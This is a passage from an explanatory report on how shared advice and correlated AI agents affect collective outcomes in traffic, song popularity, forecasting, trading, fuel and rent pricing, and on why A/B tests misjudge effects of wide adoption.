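| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The people gradually learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents in the group, the people took that road 91% of the time, and their trips were little more than half as long as the agents'. They did this without knowing how many agents there were, guessing that roughly two thirds of the group was AI whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

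When a quarter of the group were agents, people adapted enough to hide the problem completely, so a pilot at that share would have looked safe. At three quarters, people could no longer compensate. Even if all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the mean trip is 70 minutes, and the real groups' mean was within about a minute of that.

The agents bore almost all of the burden. In real use, it would fall on the people who had delegated their choices to them, rather than on bystanders as in Leonia. Differences between early and late recruits could have affected the comparison of group compositions, because the researchers filled the groups that needed the most people first.

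### Songs that become hits by accident

When many agents choose the same road, it slows down and they do badly. With songs or products, an early lead can instead attract more followers, whatever the quality. In the 2006 Music Lab study, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds". When participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, the songs' success became more unequal and varied more between worlds.

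In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent had a persona with its own musical tastes. It looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. All agents in a population ran on the same model.

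Each model had 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents made their choices without information about other agents. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight more worlds of the same size, the song list was also sorted by that number.

The first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a world's results with the agents' independent judgements. If p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in the world and q(i) is its share when agents judge alone, then

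divergence = sum over all songs of p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i))

Divergence is zero when the shares are the same. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same set-up. Suppose there are only two songs, equally popular when agents judge alone. If the first song gets 90% of recommendations in every world, divergence is 0.37 and unpredictability is zero. If the first gets 90% in one world and the second gets 90% in another, divergence is still 0.37 in each world, but unpredictability is 0.8.

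Seeing the counts increased both measures for every model. When agents saw only the counts, divergence was on average about nine times as high as among people in the original study. With a sorted list, it was four times as high. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents with the sorted list predicted a song's later popularity better than the independent judgements did.

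Groups of people also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices matched the independent ranking more closely in the second half than in the first. Among agents, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero with a sorted list.

The human comparison is only a rough benchmark. People in the Music Lab heard the songs and chose how many to sample, while the agents read lyrics and always picked four. The people also downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and in the version without sorting they saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues say that a human study with the same design is needed to rule out these differences as the explanation. The number of songs sampled does affect the results, since both measures fell when agents could pick twelve songs instead of four.

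More capable models followed the crowd less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 with a sorted list and −0.55 with counts alone, though the second fell just short of statistical significance. The sample had only 13 models, and the pattern partly reflects the gap between models that reason and those that do not.

Better models may not solve the problem. GPT-6 Luna caused a jam that an older model had avoided, and in trading tasks, more capable models make more correlated decisions. One likely reason is that agents choosing between two identical roads can only reason about one another, and the better they all do this in the same way, the more likely they are to reach the same answer. An agent judging songs can instead base an independent opinion on the lyrics and its persona, and a more capable model may use these better.

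### People who act on AI forecasts

People may restore some variety when they interpret a model's advice for themselves, as in the road game, but less if they simply adopt its answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro first asked three models that have since been replaced by newer ones (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. With errors this correlated, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of their errors by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Consulting several companies' models would therefore improve accuracy only slightly.

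This figure probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. Spiro quotes a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but a fair comparison would apply the same measure to individual people on the same questions.

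To see whether people had adopted the models' errors, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on 179 questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' answers, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

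This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the confidence interval extends to 7.3%. The second forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, so the test could miss any influence that took longer to develop. The test also used models from a later generation than those forecasters could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to copy them.

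The two groups may share errors even if nobody copies anything. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average bias across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' bias. Spiro attributes this to the models learning human biases from their training data. Five data points can't establish that, and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions, though there were only 60 of them. But if Spiro is right, a person who asks a chatbot to check a forecast may see their own mistake repeated and become more confident in it.

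None of this shows what happens when most people in a market or a city follow the same AI advice. Testing this would require an experiment that gives some groups access to a model and withholds it from others, using participants who are less expert than Metaculus forecasters.

### What a population test can reveal

An evaluator who tests one agent on the road game has no correct answer to compare the agent's choice with, because staying on the crowded road is sensible only if everyone else is about to leave it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents and should study whole populations.

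For the roads, a developer could roughly estimate the mean trip time by testing one agent. After asking it the same question many times, the developer might find that it takes the quieter road 4% of the time, and the formula would then give a mean trip of 94 minutes. But an agent's choice also depends on its recent trips, which depend on what the other agents did. When 12 of 50 agents received the warning, the same kind of calculation predicted a trip of almost exactly 60 minutes, but the actual figure was 63.5.

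For the songs, even thousands of separate tests would be misleading, because the large differences between worlds appeared only when agents could see earlier choices. When agents judged alone, two random halves of the population gave almost identical results, which would suggest that the model is highly predictable. A single run with many agents would not have revealed the differences either, because finding them requires comparing several runs that start from the same point.

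A useful test therefore needs repeated runs at several adoption shares, with separate results for agents and people. The results apply only to the model, message and mix of participants that the developer tested. In the road game, changing any one of these alone raised the mean trip time from about 65 minutes or less to more than 90.

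## Financial and pricing markets where many act on the same advice

AI agents that crowd onto one road delay each other, while traders who follow the same advice move the price, and landlords who do so may raise the rent of tenants who never see the advice. Whether the advice is right matters a great deal in financial markets, because thousands of unrelated mistakes can offset each other, but a mistake that everyone makes pushes the price in one direction.

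### The error that more traders cannot remove

Suppose N traders each estimate the value of a share, and the price settles at the average estimate. Each trader's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and the errors of any two traders have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρσ², and taking the average divides the total by N²:

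variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't contain N, so the total can't fall below it however many traders there are. The table shows the typical error in the price (its standard deviation) when each trader's own typical error is £10.

| Traders | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
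| 1 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 10 | £3.16 | £5.70 |
| 100 | £1.00 | £5.07 |
| 10,000 | £0.10 | £5.00 |

With a correlation of 0.25, 10,000 traders are only as good as four independent ones. In general, N traders with correlation ρ have an effective number of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates an effective number of this kind for markets in which ten language models bet on questions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a result that ten forecasters tuned to human preferences are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 in the formula. Some of that correlation probably comes from the questions, since models tend to fail together on hard ones and succeed together on easy ones.

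A pilot would barely detect the price error that shared advice causes. In a market of 10,000 independent traders, the typical price error is 10p. If 50 of them (0.5%) start using advice that gives their errors a correlation of 0.25 with each other, it rises to 10.3p. If 5,000 use the advice, it rises to £2.50. Even if the advice also halved each user's own error, the typical price error would be £1.25, more than 12 times what it was without the advice.

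The example exaggerates the contrast by assuming that traders acted independently before the advice arrived, the kind of assumption Hedden and Raghavan criticise. Real traders already read the same news, so the fair comparison is between how correlated their trades were before the advice and how correlated they are after it.

### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this correlation in language models that act as traders. They split each trade into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's fair value and its price, so it pushes the price towards fair value. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a response to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. This second part may be reasonable, but it doesn't cancel out if many traders share it.

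Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios with different gaps, price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated the remainder for each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general benchmarks that don't test trading, had higher correlations. A regression on the pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the benchmark. Capability was a strong predictor with both benchmarks, while coming from the same company made no significant difference.

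The non-corrective part of a single model's trades had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. By the formula, averaging seven such models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of the correlation. The evidence for this is thin. They list two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a provider effect. Each model also belongs to six of the 21 pairs, and an ordinary regression that ignores this overlap will overstate the certainty of the capability result. Single trades by these models would probably correlate less than the averages of five answers used in the study, because averaging reduces random variation.

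The floor, ρσ², can fall even as correlation rises, because a better model may make smaller errors. If ρ rose from 0.25 to 0.4 while σ² fell from 100 to 50, the floor would drop from 25 to 20.

### When AI traders improve prices

The same researchers then simulated a market with one asset over 100 rounds. Its fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. AI traders, all running on the same model, received a noisy signal of the fair value. They shared the market with noise traders, who bought and sold at random, and a market maker, who always stood ready to trade at a spread of 0.5%. After each round, the price changed by

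δ × (total bought − total sold) / number of traders

where δ is larger in a thin market, in which a given order moves the price further.

Tracking error, the average distance between price and fair value, fell steadily for all three models tested as AI traders replaced noise traders. The table shows the error that remained when every trader was an AI. Gap sensitivity is how much a model trades for each unit of difference between fair value and price. MMLU-Pro is a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

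| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Gap sensitivity | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The model with the lowest benchmark score kept the price closest to fair value because it traded most aggressively on the gap between the two. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a firm that chose the model with the highest benchmark score would have picked the one that did worst in this market.

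Aggressive trading would not help in every market. If the noise traders cancel out and a share a of traders have gap sensitivity λ, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − δλa. With λ = 1.51 and an invented δ of 0.5, full adoption removes about three quarters of the gap in each round. With δ = 1.5, the multiplier at full adoption is −1.27, so the price overshoots by more each time until traders run out of cash or shares. The overshoots grow only when adoption is above 88%. In such a market, growth in use alone could make a stable system unstable, as with the weekly forecast for the bridge.

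### When all of them read the same commentary

In another set of runs, each AI trader also received eight market comments per round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the misleading version, all eight said that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When the fair value rose from 100 to 120, a trader that accepted this would estimate the true value at below 100 and sell when it should have bought.

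With neutral commentary, AI traders still made the price more accurate at every adoption share tested, and all their orders moved it in the right direction. When the commentary was misleading, the tracking error rose with the share of AI traders, and at full adoption it was five to seven times as high as with noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

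A developer who tested the market at every adoption share, but only with accurate or neutral information, would have concluded that wider use was always better. The test also has to vary the information, because commentary that every agent reads raises ρ in the formula, whichever model each agent runs on. Mixing models from different developers removes only the part of the correlation that comes from the model.

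Several features of the simulation make the reversal larger than one should expect in practice. The commentary was unanimous, never stopped, and included an instruction, so some of the effect may be obedience rather than bad judgement. There was no better-informed trader to buy the underpriced asset. Noise traders are also a low standard of comparison, which makes the AI traders in the first experiment look better. Each setting had five runs in the first experiment and three in the second. Every population used a single model, so the experiments did not test whether a mixture of models would have done better.

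### Capability and herding

More capable models made more correlated trades in this study, but they followed the crowd less in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. The preliminary paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on investment and likewise found that AI agents herded less than people.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Herding means changing one's choice after seeing what others chose. In the song experiment, divergence would have been zero if every agent had picked the same song with or without seeing the counts. The models in the 64 scenarios never saw one another's trades, so herding could not have contributed to their correlation.

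If capable models follow the crowd less because they learn more from the evidence, they may also draw the same conclusions from it and so agree without copying each other. Both kinds of agreement put traders on the same side of the market. Hiding other agents' choices would reduce herding but not agreement that comes from shared evidence, which needs a different remedy.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) shows how this kind of agreement depends on the mix of agents. In its minority game, 11 agents each choose one of two sides in every round, and those on the less popular side win. The choices of frontier models had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 with one another, while those of weaker models had almost none. A standard measure of crowding, which equals 1.00 if everyone flips a coin, was 1.00 with no frontier agents, 0.89 with one, and 1.60 with six. A single frontier agent reduced crowding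 by exploiting the imbalances that the others left, but six interfered with one another. However, frontier agents herded less in all-frontier groups, so crowding does not simply keep growing with their share. This was a pilot experiment with only 11 agents per group.

### Pricing advice and the competitor across the road

A seller who follows pricing advice can do badly if competitors don't follow it and well if they do. Suppose two petrol stations face each other. A station whose margin is m pence a litre, and whose rival's margin is r, sells 12 − 2m + r thousand litres a day (all numbers are invented). Pricing software recommends a margin of 6p. A station without the software sets whatever price earns it the most, given the other's price.

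| Stations using the software | Margin | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4p at both | £320 each |
| One | 6p at the user, 4.5p at the rival | £270 for the user, £405 for the rival |
| Both | 6p at both | £360 each |

In a trial at one station, that station would lose £50 a day by following the advice, and its rival's customers would pay only half a penny more per litre. If both stations follow the advice, both gain and every driver pays 2p more per litre. Either station could then earn £405 by cutting its margin to 4.5p, so the high price lasts only if the software doesn't undercut. Software that learns from experience might stop cutting prices after learning that cuts provoke retaliation, even without an agreement between the stations.

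Data from German fuel stations fit this pattern. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the stations after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set prices, such as how often it changed them and how fast it responded to rivals. Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins stayed about the same if only one adopted, but rose if both did, by 28% in the 2020 version of the study. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted, which suggests the software needed time to learn.

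This evidence comes from a real market rather than a simulation, and it shows a harm that depends on the adoption share. But stations chose when to adopt rather than being randomly assigned, and some of the inferred adoption dates may be wrong. The researchers tried to correct for this by using decisions at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. If their findings are right, a six-month trial would have missed the effect even with both stations taking part.

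### Rents set with shared software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, class actions accused RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators of using it to collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US Justice Department later brought its own case. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said the software used private, competitively sensitive data from rival landlords and enabled them to compete less. They also objected to features that limited rent cuts (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

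RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A federal judge approved the deal the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* lists the main terms. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data in real-time pricing, and certain data for training its models must be at least a year old. The software may no longer accept recommended rents automatically unless the user has turned that feature on. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

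The class actions ended in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The settlements cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 from landlords using RealPage's pricing software, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. A separate lawsuit by the District of Columbia continues, but a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

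The main cases ended in settlements, so they do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Landlords who use the same software might charge more because they compete less, or because each has become better at judging what tenants will pay. The German study could partly separate these explanations by comparing stations with and without competitors. A landlord's own trial could not separate them, and it would record higher rent as extra revenue without counting the cost to tenants.

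The Justice Department's terms mostly restrict what information the software uses and how it is applied, not how many landlords may have it. If private data caused the problem, those restrictions may be enough. In the petrol example, though, the stations shared no private data, and the harm came from both following the same advice.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

The best-known case of losses from similar trading strategies is older than modern AI. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unusually large losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode by simulating a simple strategy of that type, which buys shares that have recently done worse than the market and sells those that have done better. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and regained 5.92% on the 10th.

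Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the price of shares that similar funds also owned. Those funds traded largely with borrowed money, so their losses forced them to sell too, which caused further losses. When the selling stopped, prices recovered, but funds that had already sold did not benefit. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so this remains an inference, though the quick rebound supports it. If the shares had become less valuable, their prices would probably not have recovered within a day.

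No one could have seen this danger in a fund's past results, because those results came partly from years when less money followed the same strategies. The losses could happen even if the funds were right about every company, as long as their portfolios were similar and someone had a reason to sell.

### AI agents trading real money

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts that traded 12 memecoins, which are joke-themed cryptocurrencies, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each account had its own AI agent, with settings and instructions from its owner, but all the agents ran on the same Qwen model.

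On 1 March, 1,544 of the accounts, 45% of those active, bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the three weeks. The researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes.

The rush on 1 March is the clearest sign of common behaviour. The other two figures are harder to interpret. The group averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes, so ten sales are not many. The organisers also removed the weakest token from time to time, and with fewer tokens to choose from, even agents choosing at random would have overlapped more. Human traders rush into memecoins too, and the study had no comparable group of people in the same market.

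A later system from the same developers suggests one cause. Its agents saw a short leaderboard that included the three assets with the largest price rises. They were 1.75 times as likely to pick the third-place asset, the last one shown, as the fourth-place asset, although the two hardly differed otherwise. The display therefore directed many agents to the same assets. A developer can test and change a display much more easily than a model's tendencies.

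These agents traded in small, speculative markets where sudden rushes are common. For markets that matter to the wider economy, researchers still rely on simulations. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, for example, feeds measurements of language models' decisions into an artificial market to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash. None of the academic trading systems the paper rates includes the safety controls that market rules require.

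### What central banks report and what they fear

Central banks have warned about correlated AI behaviour for several years, mostly as a future risk. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds (ETFs) replaced their holdings about once a month, while most actively managed share ETFs took more than a year. It saw a danger of herd-like selling under stress, but also expected AI to make markets more efficient. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that AI could lead firms to take correlated positions. It noted that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well.

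Breeden (2026), a Bank of England deputy governor, said in the speech *Agents of change* that by mid-2026 trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, and she raised the possibility of a kill switch that would halt trading across a whole market. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on simulated markets in which language models manage portfolios. One reason for the work, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), is that decisions could become more uniform.

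The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that agents which do exactly what their users intend could still speed up deposit withdrawals or shifts between investments, leaving firms and authorities less time to react. The losses and price swings it describes as having already happened had other causes, and are much closer to the events of August 2007 than to a failure of AI. Hedge funds with similar strategies and a lot of debt appear to have pushed up French government bond yields by selling, and leveraged funds amplified falls in South Korean shares.

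The committee may not have much warning before this changes. In a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used AI agents to support human decisions, and 46% used agents that could act within set limits. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. Low autonomy is only partly reassuring, since people who accept the same recommendation can move a market just as agents can. The survey also counts firms rather than decisions, so the 46% could account for a tiny part of trading in a given market or most of it. Their agents could run on one model or dozens.

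## Experiments that estimate the effect of wide adoption

A central bank cannot give half the traders in a bond market the same AI agent as an experiment. Companies that run navigation apps and websites can come closer to doing this, and they already routinely experiment on their users. Most of these experiments are A/B tests, in which the company randomly gives a new version to some users (the treatment group), leaves the rest with the old one (the control group), and compares the average outcomes of the two groups.

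A safety case for wide release needs an estimate of the full-adoption effect, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone getting the advice and nobody getting it. Neither condition occurs in an A/B test, because some people get the advice and others don't. The test still gives the right answer if what one person receives doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, as with the sepsis dosing system. The estimate can be wrong in size or even direction if it does affect others, which experimenters call interference.

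### What an A/B test measures

In the two-road example, an app tells its users to take road B, which 30% of drivers already use out of habit. If a share a of drivers receive the tip, the users' trip takes 44 + 56a minutes, and the average trip for non-users takes 66.4 − 22.4a. An A/B test measures the difference:

users − non-users = 78.4a − 22.4 minutes

| Share with the tip | Users (minutes) | Non-users (minutes) | A/B result for users | Mean trip compared with no tip |
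|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45.1 | 66.0 | 20.8 faster | 0.9 faster |
| 2/7 (about 29%) | 60 | 60 | No difference | 6.4 faster |
| 50% | 72 | 55.2 | 16.8 slower | 2.8 faster |
| 90% | 94.4 | 46.2 | 48.2 slower | 23.2 slower |
| 100% | 100 | – | – | 33.6 slower |

With 2% of drivers in the treatment group, users save about 21 minutes, yet full adoption would make the average trip 34 minutes longer. The test would show no difference between users and non-users at exactly the share of users that shortens the average trip the most. With 50%, users' trips take 17 minutes longer than non-users', so a developer would probably withdraw the tip, even though the average driver is better off than with no tip.

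The test goes wrong because the non-users do not represent a city without the app. At 50% adoption, their average trip has fallen from 66.4 minutes to 55.2 because many users have left road A. That is a benefit of the tip, but it makes the tip look worse in the comparison. The A/B result does correctly show whether one more driver would save time by following the advice, given how many others follow it.

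The same thing happens when people compete for a limited stock. Suppose 1,000 customers want one of 100 holiday flats, and a booking site tests a search page that makes customers twice as likely to book. If half of them see the new page, they get about 67 flats and the control group gets 33. The new page appears to double bookings, but if everyone saw it, the total would still be 100.

Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, recommend randomising whichever side of the market is smaller. Here that means applying the new design to half the flats instead of half the customers. Nearly every flat gets booked either way, so the test correctly finds almost no effect. Companies often randomise the larger side because it gives a larger sample, but Johari and Murthy prove that in very unbalanced markets, under fairly mild conditions, doing so does not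 improve the order of precision and can leave much more bias. Their result covers bookings of single items and does not carry over easily to a road, which slows down for everyone instead of selling out.

### Two versions that share a log

Recommender systems have a further source of interference. Companies usually retrain both versions in an A/B test on one pool of data, so each version learns from user choices that the other influenced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

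One company ran an experiment on a recommender system with millions of users. It assigned whole countries to treatment or control, and in the treated countries the system recommended recently published content more often. The algorithm did not change in the control countries, but engagement with recent content was higher in those whose users had previously watched much the same things as users in the treated countries. Among the treated countries, this overlap made almost no difference.

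The likely explanation is that viewers in the treated countries generated data on which new items were appealing, and the control algorithm used these data to recommend the same items to people with similar tastes. The control group therefore received part of the treatment, which shrinks the measured difference. The evidence is a correlation across countries, based on a before-and-after comparison, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous. Countries with similar audiences might also have developed a taste for the same new content independently, but this wouldn't explain why overlap mattered only in the control group.

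Their simulations, with 100 users and 1,000 items, suggest that the error can be large. When two algorithms shared data, users in the worst cases took up an algorithm's recommendations at nearly ten times the rate they would have if it had run alone.

### When the worse algorithm wins

Companies can tolerate some error in the estimated size of an effect if the test still picks the better version. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when a test will do so. The paper models a recommender as a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns from the results. The algorithm must divide its choices between exploring options it has little data on and exploiting the one that looks best so far.

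Suppose again that there are two new films, and that 40% of visitors would watch A if offered it and 50% would watch B. A "greedy" version always offers the film with the better record. If only three of the first ten visitors offered B watch it, the greedy version may offer A from then on, so B's record cannot improve. A second version offers a random film to one visitor in five and the current favourite to the others. B soon becomes its favourite, and 49% of its visitors then watch something, compared with 40% for a greedy version that has settled on A.

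In an A/B test with a shared log, the greedy version learns about B from the other version's data. It then offers B to everyone and reaches 50%, one point ahead of the version that explored. A company that trusted the test would release the greedy version to all users, and the next good film with an unlucky start would remain unrecommended.

Li and colleagues prove this result for several standard algorithms. They measure regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. A greedy algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it runs alongside an algorithm that explores enough. The test therefore gives the wrong sign when the worse algorithm explores too little. It gives the right sign when the worse algorithm explores too much, because that algorithm's experiments add to its own regret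 whether or not the data are shared.

A developer usually doesn't know in advance which case applies. Li and colleagues suggest tracking the average over all users as the developer gives more of them the version that appears better. If that average gets worse, the ranking of the versions may be wrong. The same check would detect the problem with the two-road tip, because the mean trip gets longer once adoption passes 2/7.

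However, the warning may come late, because a greedy algorithm needs only a little of the other version's data. The average might not fall until the other version has almost no users left. The proofs also assume that the same option is best for everyone, whereas commercial recommenders exist largely because people's tastes differ.

### Separating the data

An obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own group's data, but recommenders get worse with less data. If 5% of users are in the treatment group, the new version learns from a nineteenth as much new data as the old one, which biases the comparison against it. Brennan and colleagues describe a design in which the company sets aside a control group of the same size, with its own data, and leaves everyone else out of the analysis, so that both versions are equally short of data. Li and colleagues add that large companies run many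 tests at once and would have to train and store separate neural networks for each.

A stricter design also divides the items, so that treated users see only one half of the catalogue and control users see only the other. This separates the groups more completely but leaves each version with fewer items to recommend.

Brennan and colleagues compare these designs with a third one, which groups similar users into clusters and gives everyone in a cluster the same version. In a simple case of their model, data from either version are equally useful to both. Suppose the new version would generate better data, which would raise viewing by four percentage points if everyone used it (an invented figure). An ordinary A/B test misses all four points, because both groups benefit equally from the better data. Splitting the data into equal halves misses two, because the new version learns from only half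 the users. Clustering misses a fraction equal to the share of learning that crosses between clusters, so if that share is 20%, it misses 0.8 points.

By this reasoning, clustering is the better choice if less than half the learning crosses cluster boundaries. But in the main simulations, clustering reduced the bias least, and dividing both users and items reduced it most. The best design depends on the algorithms and on how cleanly the users divide into groups.

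Separate data do nothing about competition for a shared resource. Two navigation models with separate logs still send their users down the same roads.

### Clusters that leak

For traffic, the natural cluster is a whole city. If everyone in one city gets the advice and nobody in another does, drivers in the two groups don't meet. Comparing them assumes that little influence crosses between the cities and that the cities are otherwise comparable. A few cities are rarely enough, because traffic in Milan and Rome, for example, could differ for many reasons besides the advice.

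Online markets seldom have such clear boundaries. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes the problem at LinkedIn, which wants to know how a new feed affects the people who post. Some of a poster's viewers may have the new feed while others have the old one, so LinkedIn forms a cluster around each poster and tries to give all of that poster's viewers the same version.

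With an older method, about 30% of posters' connections, weighted by how much poster and viewer interact, were still with viewers in the wrong group. The researchers tried discarding every poster for whom this share, the leakage, was above 20%. That removed about 85% of the sample, from 2.2 million posters to 339,000, but reduced overall leakage only to 28.7%, because the discarded posters' viewers still interacted with the posters who remained. A new method gradually removes the posters with the most leakage and reassigns their viewers each time, which brings overall leakage below 10%. Starting by grouping posters with overlapping audiences reduces leakage by roughly another 56%, but never to zero.

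The method starts by excluding the posters with the largest audiences, because they connect too many clusters, so the posters who remain are also unusual. Su and Yan reweight the results to represent all posters and correct for the remaining leakage with a formula that works only if their assumptions about how influence spreads are right. For a safety case, leaving out the most influential people could matter more than the leakage.

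Another drawback of randomising small areas independently is that the condition of interest may hardly ever occur. If a coin flip decides whether each district gets an intervention, a district with six neighbours has one chance in 64 that all of them get it too. If only 10% of districts get it, the chance is one in a million. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, study this with a simulator based on 3.1 million ride-hailing trips in New York. The platform wants to pay drivers extra to serve certain zones, but this can draw them away from neighbouring zones where people already wait longest. Even after six months of simulated half-hour trials, the log contained exact matches for only 17–19% of the plans under consideration.

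The platform can estimate the other plans from similar conditions, but this adds an error that ordinary confidence intervals don't include. In the scenario where only underserved zones lost drivers, a rule that relied on the best estimates broke the limit on harm to those zones in 16% of its selections. Kim and colleagues added an allowance for the worst error the estimation could plausibly cause, which reduced the figure to 0.06%. However, the rule then selected no plan in about a quarter of the runs. The allowance doesn't protect against kinds of spillover that the model leaves out.

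### Varying the share from region to region

An experiment on job advice comes closest to measuring what a safety case needs. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) gave unemployed people an online dashboard with information on vacancies and suggested occupations. They first randomised the share of job seekers in each region who would get the advice, and then randomly chose the individuals within each region.

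The advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% in regions where fewer than half of job seekers received it. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a summary of the same experiment by Altmann, Glenny and Mahlstedt, reports that where more than 75% received the advice, recipients did about as well as the control group and significantly worse than recipients in regions where a low share received it. Data on applications suggest that the advice changed which occupations people competed for, so more people presumably applied for the same vacancies.

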